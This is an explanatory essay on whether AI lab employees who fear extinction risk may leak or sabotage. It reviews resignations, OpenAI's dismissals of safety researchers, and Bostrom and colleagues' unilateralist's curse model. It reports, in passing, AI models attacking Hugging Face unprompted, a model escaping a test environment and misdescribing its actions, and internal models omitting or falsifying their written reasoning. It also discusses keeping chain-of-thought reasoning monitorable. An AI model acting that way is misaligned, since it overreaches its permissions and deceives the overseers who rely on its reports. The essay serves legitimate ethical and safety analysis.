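# The unilateralist's curse and safety-motivated leaking or sabotage by AI lab staff

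## Which actions are in dispute, and why would anyone consider them?

Some employees of AI companies believe that the systems they help build could kill most or all of humanity. People disagree about whether an employee who believes this may only argue and resign, or may also leak confidential material, obstruct a project or destroy it. Part of the disagreement concerns the unilateralist's curse, the tendency of a harmful act to happen too often when each of several well-meaning people can carry it out alone.

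In an invented case, an engineer works on the team preparing her company's next training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. She is worried because the previous model broke out of a test environment during internal tests, and its written explanations of its behaviour did not match what it had done. She thinks it reckless to train a more capable model before anyone understands why. Her managers have read the same results, but they judge that the safeguards will hold and add that a delay would give the lead to a less careful rival. The run starts in three weeks. The engineer can read documents that no journalist or regulator has seen, and she has access to the systems the run depends on. Two hundred of her colleagues have the same access, and most of them have seen the test results and kept working.

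Her employer is a lab, the field's term for a company that develops frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models built so far. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing the weights takes enormous computing power, but copying them takes comparatively little. Anyone who has a copy can run and alter the model, and the lab has no reliable way to retrieve it.

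A safety-motivated insider is an employee or director with authorised access who acts to reduce the danger from AI. This excludes employees who sell secrets or work for a rival or a foreign state, and outside protesters, who have no access. Motives can be mixed, and someone with a grievance against a manager can also sincerely believe that the manager is endangering the world.

### The options

The engineer could do any of the following, set out roughly in order of severity.

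- Internal objection: she tells her managers, colleagues or the board that the run is dangerous and asks them to stop or change it.
- Refusing a task: she openly declines a particular piece of work and stays in her job.
- Resigning: she leaves, and takes her labour and skill away from the project.
- Speaking publicly: she gives her own view of the danger under her own name, without disclosing confidential material.
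- Reporting to a regulator: she gives evidence of wrongdoing or serious danger to a public body with the power to act on it.
- Leaking to the press: she passes confidential material to a journalist without permission.
- Work slowdown: she stays in the job and deliberately does less or worse work.
- Leaking model weights: she hands the trained model itself to outsiders, or publishes it.
- Destroying work: she deletes or damages what the project needs, so that the run fails or has to start again.

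Some familiar terms each cover more than one action on this list. Whistleblowing means disclosing evidence of wrongdoing or serious danger to someone able to act on it. Reporting to a regulator qualifies, as does disclosing material to a journalist if it shows a danger. A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential material, whether or not it reveals wrongdoing, so a person who publishes model weights has leaked but is not necessarily a whistleblower. Sabotage is deliberately damaging, corrupting or obstructing an employer's work. It includes destruction, and also a slowdown if the employee intends to delay the project.

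The list is ordered loosely by how far each act departs from what the employer has agreed to and how much of the decision the engineer takes away from other people. This order is open to dispute, and a moral ranking would need more argument than a list can give. If she objects, resigns or reports, then managers, directors or officials still decide whether the run goes ahead. Even a newspaper story has an effect only if readers and officials respond to it. Once she has published the weights, the consequences follow whatever anyone else concludes. A slowdown is near the bottom, though it may look mild, because it usually depends on deceiving colleagues who rely on her work, some of whom may be working on safety.

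### Why some staff think the stakes are extreme

The last few options come up because some staff think AI could cause human extinction, as several of them said publicly in September 2026. Hardly anyone would consider these options over an ordinary dispute about a product.

Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt they had to beat their rivals because they didn't trust any of them to behave better. He also claimed that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

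Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend), answered that Coxon was right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his estimate, a chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up that International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports, he put the risk from current models at "low". He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That qualification matters to the engineer's case because she needs a reason to think that the next run in particular is dangerous, which a general estimate for the decade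 does not provide.

Other insiders voiced similar concerns. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, though he was writing in a personal capacity and from his impression of colleagues, not a poll. At OpenAI, Mikita Balesni also put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Jasmine Wang warned against speeding towards recursive self-improvement. The Standard recalled both posts in its account of the pair's reported dismissal some weeks later. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the week Coxon resigned, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, as Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential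 risks of AI*.

It is harder to say how many of their colleagues agree. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but a person can sign such a letter without holding any particular view about extinction. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told Mills that many employees no longer thought the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some insiders believed that researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The people Mills interviewed may well be more worried than the average employee, but her account shows that people inside real companies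 disagree about whether to train new models at all, which is also the dispute in the engineer's case.

The worried staff can point to events. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to, and Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged that their own systems had carried out hacks. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes left out the written reasoning that researchers have long used to check models, or had produced a misleading version of it. In its August 2026 assessment, summarised by International Business Times, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from automated AI research as low but said it had become less confident in that judgement. These reports make loss of control over a model a practical concern, but they fall well short of showing that it would end in everyone's death.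 For that claim, the staff rely on arguments about systems that do not yet exist.

Outside the labs, estimates of a similar size have circulated for years. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has said 10% to 20%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which collects several such figures, observes that inside a lab "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders tend to hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe announced by an aircraft maker's head of safety. An employee who wants to base a drastic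 act on the figure has to decide whether it is a literal estimate of risk or an expression of uncertainty.

### Two communities behind the debate

The habit of putting a probability on such an event owes much to the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason well by holding beliefs with degrees of confidence and revising them as evidence comes in. They were arguing about superhuman AI long before most computer scientists took the subject seriously. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Aaron Scher of MIRI gave the institute's view in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that superintelligence built with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

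Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely through the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and at first focused mostly on charity for the world's poorest people. Part of the movement later turned to dangers that could end civilisation, and many of its members now work on AI risk, some of them inside labs. Effective altruists tend to judge a donation, a career or a resignation by how much better it would make the world, and they could judge a leak the same way. The two communities overlap heavily, and a person can share their fears about AI without belonging to either.

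### Experts and colleagues who reject the estimates

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI, because all the information people take in will pass through it. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extinction arguments science fiction that helps labs recruit a certain kind of employee. A Pentagon official also dismissed Coxon's warning.

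Some people who have worked inside the labs are also sceptical. The BBC interviewed several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta or DeepMind, and the Albanian news site Mesazhi relayed the interviews in *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon there found his fears exaggerated and lacking in detail. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. The complaint about detail has some merit. Coxon conceded that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios, and in the scenarios that outside analysts have worked out most fully, such as an attack with an engineered virus, people plan and direct the attack.

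The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures are speculation presented as quantification. They grant that concrete evidence of an extinction risk might arrive too late to be useful, but point out that governments have to set priorities among speculative dangers and do not spend much effort on alien invasion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic intervention. A probability too unreliable to support a law seems at least as unreliable a basis for one employee's decision to destroy a project. But an unreliable estimate could be too low as well as too high, so their criticism does not by itself show that the danger is small.

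Financial interests make the testimony on every side harder to judge. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when the September statements appeared, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was marketing. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Staff who stay have a financial reason to play down the danger. None of this settles who is right about the risk, and the engineer has to choose while informed people, including some with access like hers, hold opposite views.

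### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose she accepts Hubinger's figure, rounded to 10%. Multiplying the roughly eight billion people alive by a 10% chance of extinction gives 800 million expected deaths. An act that lowered the chance to 9.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, which makes a broken contract or even a prison sentence look small. But if her leak gave careless people access to a dangerous model, or her sabotage led the lab to shut its safety staff out of decisions, the chance might rise to 10.1%, adding eight million expected deaths. She can infer from the size of the danger that her choice may matter enormously, but not whether a given act would help.

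She could make two kinds of error. She could act when she should not, because the run is safe, because her act would make a dangerous situation worse, or because a milder step would have worked as well with less harm. She could also stay passive when she should act, because the run is as dangerous as she fears, nobody with authority is going to stop it, and she had a means that would have worked. She cannot guard fully against both. If she demands near-certainty before doing anything drastic, she will seldom make the first error but may well make the second. Acting on a strong suspicion makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Waiting usually keeps her other options open, unless this run is the last chance to intervene, but once she publishes the weights she cannot make them secret again.

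Her two hundred colleagues face the same choice. The weights get out if even one of them wrongly decides a leak is justified, while a dangerous run goes ahead unopposed only if all of them stay silent.

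## What have worried employees at AI labs done so far?

As far as the public record shows, employees who share the engineer's fears have mostly kept to the milder options on her list. They have argued inside the company, resigned, and warned the public under their own names. A few have lost their jobs over alleged leaks. The best documented case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, all of whom deny leaking anything.

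### Resigning and warning the public

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to disparage the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned, which for many made up most of their pay. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were about 85% of his family's net worth.

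Kokotajlo then described the terms to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, whose reporting made the practice public in May 2024. Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo's disclosure led to a definite change, which is unusual among these cases. It probably helped that anyone could check his complaint by reading the clause, and that OpenAI could drop the clause without slowing its research.

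Other departures from OpenAI that year had less tangible results. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, resigned in May and wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who left the same month, had run the superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team had never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised it. By late August eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, though some may have left for reasons other than protest. Some who do protest give outsiders little to act on. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril"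 when he quit in February 2026, but he did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. His post had more than 115 million views by the following day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his unvested shares there, but he still owned shares in OpenAI.

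Coxon revealed no specific wrongdoing, though many headlines called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that in his posts he urged researchers across the industry to "call for different conditions" and suggested agreements between rivals to slow down, or a temporary ban on some advances in capability.

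Within days, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's, had endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research. This was not all Coxon's doing. The employees' letter about pacing dated from July, and a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack, which Coxon himself had found alarming, had appeared at the end of August.

David Robinson was far more involved in OpenAI's safety work than Coxon was in Anthropic's. He spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling models with dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. At the start of October 2026, he explained in The Atlantic that he had resigned because he objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the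 safeguards when problems emerged. He thought this approach had served the company well but was no longer good enough for the more capable systems to come.

Robinson wanted AI companies to adopt the kind of layered backups that keep one person's mistake from turning into a disaster at a nuclear power plant (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he also wanted new science to make people confident of how models behave when nobody is looking, before anyone built significantly more capable systems. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had shelved the launch of a model that week after the model failed its safety tests.

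When Robinson resigned, he gave up a job shaping what OpenAI told the public about its models, and somebody else will write the next safety report. Employees who resign in protest can usually speak more freely, and their sacrifice makes them more believable, but they lose their say in future decisions and their knowledge of the company starts to go out of date.

### The first dismissals over alleged leaks

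In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. It was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the superalignment team. Aschenbrenner was also an ally of Sutskever, who reportedly had a key role in the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, but that connection is not evidence of OpenAI's motives.

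Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security. He said he had checked it for anything sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers for comments, and that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI at the time. If that is what happened, he and the company mainly disagreed about whether the document contained anything confidential.

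### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had all worked on AI safety for years before OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, they helped write a paper on monitorability, which is how well people can check a model's reasoning from what it writes while working. Leading models work through hard problems in a written scratchpad called a chain of thought. They wanted companies to keep chains of thought monitorable because these give people a rare view of how a model reaches its decisions.

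By the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets from it before sharing it with him.

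Korbak had a different reason to deal with Greenblatt, since both were working on a limited inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI allowed the inquiry after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI nevertheless put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help interpret the logs. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

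On 1 September The Information published a story about the design of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and within weeks OpenAI was investigating who had leaked it. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Journal first reported the firings on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

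In posts quoted by Understanding AI, the three say that OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says managers told him orally, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

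Wang says the only reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. According to Wang, her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, so she opened a sensitive one by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it hard to tell what OpenAI did object to.

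Korbak and Balesni add that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages, a setting Korbak calls a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Because the messages no longer exist, no one can use them to check whether the researchers passed on secrets.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They state that they were not the source of The Information's story and do not know who was. They say they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This argument makes their denial more plausible, since someone who wants the whole industry to avoid a design has good reason not to advertise that a leading lab is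 using it. Pachocki himself worried about setting off a race towards models that nobody can monitor. But the argument does not prove their denial, because a person could also leak such a story in the hope that public pressure would stop the work.

All three also wrote in the letter that they believed they had followed the norms of the time. They said that Korbak had been working on an unprecedented investigation for which the company was writing policies as it went along, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They complained that conduct that was normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, and to avoid developments that would make its models even harder to monitor. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may deal with outside safety organisations, because they had heard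 that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express reproduces. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what that breach was. They denied that the company had fired the three for raising concerns and said it never fires anyone for that. They agreed with the three that preserving monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. The leaders added that OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private and did not think a public back-and-forth would help.

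There are three separate allegations. The first is that one of the three employees gave The Information its story. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse them of that, though its leak inquiry led to their dismissal, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The second is that they passed secrets to Greenblatt or other outside researchers, which they deny. The third and mildest is that they broke company rules on how to handle information or which channels to use. This has some support, since Korbak acknowledges using Signal and OpenAI says it had not approved the app. It is disputed whether he understood at the time that this was forbidden.

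The motive for the dismissals is also unproven. Korbak believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. According to Scripps News, Balesni wrote that it fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Understanding AI reasonably points out that a company that had retaliated against critics would have strong incentives not to admit it, but people who had leaked would also have strong incentives to deny it, so neither side's word can settle the matter. The timing doesn't help much either, because the three were among the most outspoken people on a disputed subject, and the same work brought at least two of them into regular contact with the man whom investigators reportedly suspected. OpenAI also questioned other employees, and outsiders do not know what set these three apart.

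Which account is right matters for the ethics of acting alone. If the researchers' version is accurate, the case is hardly an example of unilateral action, because Balesni had talked to executives and a board member and Korbak was doing a job that OpenAI had given him. If one of them knowingly gave away secrets that the company had told him to protect, he replaced its judgement with his own. The public evidence also doesn't rule out a possibility between these two, in which an employee honestly misjudged how much he could share with an outside expert his employer had told him to work with.

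The argument about outside access continued into the autumn. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, promising the four assessors "deep access" to its internal models and systems. All three dismissed researchers criticised the terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they thought the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to and fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements to their access in the week he left.

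The choice of partners is a little surprising, because Balesni had helped to found Apollo Research and METR had by then hired Greenblatt. OpenAI evidently does not object to contact with these organisations in itself, so its complaint must concern what the researchers shared or how they shared it. That is consistent with both the company's statements and the researchers' complaint that nobody had told them clearly what was allowed.

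### Sabotage and the theft of weights

None of the cases described here involves sabotage, or an employee who took or published model weights out of concern for safety. The accusations against Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Korbak and Balesni are about information, and the one against Wang is about an email account.

Such cases may still have occurred. Resignation letters are meant for the public, and leaks to newspapers become visible once printed, but a lab that discovered deliberate damage to its systems might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or embarrassing its security staff. It might also mistake the damage for an accident or never notice it. An employee who deliberately works slowly may look like one who is struggling. Undetected or undisclosed cases would be missing from the record, so the record can't show how common they are.

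Companies sometimes publicise losses of confidential information when they have a reason to. In a commercial dispute with Apple, OpenAI alleged that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased hardware to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. The allegation is unproven and unrelated to safety, but the lawsuit gave OpenAI a motive to describe it in detail. OpenAI would have much less to gain from describing a theft by one of its worried researchers.

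The record also leaves out everyone who thought about leaking or obstructing a project and decided against it. Several thousand people work at the leading labs, and many of them have read the same test results as the colleagues who quit. Nobody knows how many of them have considered doing either, or why they didn't.

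## What is the unilateralist's curse?

When any of two hundred employees at an AI lab could leak a document, the one with the most favorable view of leaking it decides for everybody, and that person may well be the one who has misjudged the leak most. The unilateralist's curse can therefore arise even when everyone means well.

The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The paper begins with a hypothetical case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. If they publish, other researchers could prepare defences, but somebody could also use the discovery to build a weapon. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

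Some of Bostrom and colleagues' examples are real. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a grazier, made a mistake when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many others could have done the same but hadn't, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

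### The model

Suppose that N people could each carry out the same act, and it makes no difference who does it. The act has a true value V for the common good, which is positive if the act would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows V. Person i estimates it as V + d<sub>i</sub>, where d<sub>i</sub> is that person's error. The errors are random, independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Everyone cares only about the common good and acts if their own estimate is above zero.

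Let F be the distribution function of the error, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. A person holds back from a harmful act if their error is no larger than −V, which has probability F(−V). Because the errors are independent, the probability that all N people hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The act therefore happens with probability

P(at least one person acts) = 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

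Suppose an act has V = −1 and errors follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so one person deciding alone acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With ten people, each as careful and accurate as that one, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.84<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%.

The group can protect itself if each person acts only when they estimate the act's value to be clearly above zero. The table shows the chance of a wrong act when V = −1, and the minimum estimate each person would have to require before acting to reduce that chance to 5%.

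| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts wrongly | Estimate each must demand for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 200 | almost 100% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 2.9 |

The required estimate rises slowly with group size, and a group a hundred times larger needs less than twice the margin. The extra caution also prevents fewer good acts than one might expect. If ten people each require an estimate of 1.6, at least one of them will still carry out an act with a true value of +1 more than 95% of the time, because only one estimate has to be that high. A single person who requires an estimate of 0.6 would carry out the same act only about 64% of the time.

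Without the higher bar, almost all mistakes are harmful acts that someone takes. A group of ten misses an act with a value of +1 only if all ten badly underestimate it, which happens about once in a hundred million cases, whereas one large enough overestimate leads to a harmful act. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the article, proves that the chance of a wrong act approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the act look good to anyone.

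The size of the harm relative to people's usual errors matters too. An act with a value of −3 is so plainly bad that someone in a group of ten will take it only about 1% of the time, but in a group of two hundred the chance rises to 24%. The curse is therefore strongest for acts that are moderately harmful or very hard to judge.

The curse can arise even when nobody's judgment is biased. Excessive optimism is a separate problem, since it would often lead even a sole decision-maker to go wrong. If people are too pessimistic, the curse may partly offset their bias. The model is nearly the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that explains why large groups can be wise. As a group grows, random errors cancel out and its average estimate gets closer to the truth. But its highest estimate gets further above the truth, and that estimate determines whether someone acts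 when any member can act alone.

The curse is worse when an act is irreversible, but it also arises with reversible acts. People may notice the damage late, waste effort repairing it, or get stuck in a conflict where one side keeps undoing what the other keeps doing.

### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse, a problem economists knew from auctions. Several companies bid for an item that would be worth about the same to any of them, and each estimates its value. The company with the highest estimate tends to win and pay too much, and the problem gets worse with more bidders. Bidders want a profit, whereas the people in the HIV case want to help everyone, but in both situations the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome.

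A careful bidder offers less than her own estimate, which economists call bid shading. She asks what the item would be worth if her estimate were the highest, since she pays only in that case.

People often forget to do this. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses an experiment that the economists Holt and Sherman published in 1994. In one version, bidders who ignored what winning would imply were liable to offer too much, and bids averaged 3.78, compared with about 3 for fully rational players. In another version, the same oversight led to bids that were too low, and the average was 0.74, compared with a predicted bid of about 1. In a version where the oversight made no difference, bids averaged 2.03, almost exactly the rational bid. This pattern suggests that the bidders made one specific mistake and weren't just reckless.

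### Spoilers

A spoiler is someone who can single-handedly stop or ruin what others have chosen to do. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, and Baldr stayed in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains some vetoes, but others may reflect sincere doubt that the resolution would do good.

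The same mathematics applies, with the signs reversed, when any member of a group can block a plan. If the plan has a true value of +1 and any of ten people can block it, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will wrongly do so, and the most pessimistic person decides for everyone. The same warning therefore applies to an employee who wrecks a training run, acting as a spoiler, and to one who publishes model weights, undertaking something new.

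### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as a remedy. It applies to someone who acts for the common good and is one of several people able to undertake or spoil the same project. She should become less likely to act alone, enough that if everyone in the group did the same, the group would no longer be expected to act too often. Broadly, she gives weight to what the group would decide instead of relying only on her own judgment. The principle still allows acting alone in some cases. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow it: deliberating together, reasoning as if one's own choice would decide the outcome, and deferring to a group rule.

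#### Deliberating together

If the HIV researchers shared their evidence and reasons, the dissenter might find that he had overlooked something, or the others might come to agree with him. To do this, they need time, they need to know who else could act, and they need a safe way to talk. If they disagree about whether to release dangerous information, explaining that information to everyone concerned may itself release it.

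People often still disagree after a thorough discussion. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people must reach the same conclusion if they start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions and rationality, but real people start from different assumptions.

Discussion may also fail to correct an error that everyone shares. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants revised their judgments after receiving signals from their peers. The further a group's initial judgments were from the evidence on average, the larger its members' errors and the lower their payoffs, even after controlling for each person's own initial bias. A shared bias seems to have led people to give more weight to peers who were wrong in the same way.

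#### Reasoning as if one were pivotal

Someone who can't consult the others can still reason about their decisions. Her choice affects the outcome only if she is pivotal, which for a leak means that nobody else leaks. She should therefore ask how good the leak would be if everyone else who could have made it had decided against it. Someone who could block an action on her own should instead assume that everyone else wants to go ahead.

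Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make her if good and bad acts are equally common and both V and the errors follow the standard normal distribution. The best rule for two people is to act only on estimates above 0.54, and for four people, above 1. A person who alone can act needs no margin. These thresholds take into account both the harmful acts and the good acts that a stricter rule would prevent. The 5% rule in the table limits only the harmful acts, so its threshold for four people is slightly higher.

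To apply such a rule, she needs to know roughly how many others could act, how reliable their judgment is and how often acts of this kind turn out well. The authors doubt that most people could do the calculation. They add that the value of a real decision can seldom be expressed as a single number that people can compare.

#### Deferring to a group rule

A person can also keep her own opinion and let the group decide what to do. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule is arbitrary, but it works fairly well in the model because one person decides instead of ten. When V = −1, the chance of a wrong act drops from 82% to 16%.

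No one is likely to adopt that rule, so "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests more acceptable ones. People can defer to laws and customs that already discourage acting alone. For example, after two studies that some thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for dangerous information, although no law required it. Where no suitable institution exists, people can create a procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research.

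They could also hold a majority vote, which does better than the tallest-person rule under the model's assumptions. Someone who can't organise a vote can imagine one and act only if she thinks most of those able to act would approve. She may overestimate how many colleagues agree with her, but if she knows she is unusually enthusiastic, imagining the vote will still restrain her somewhat.

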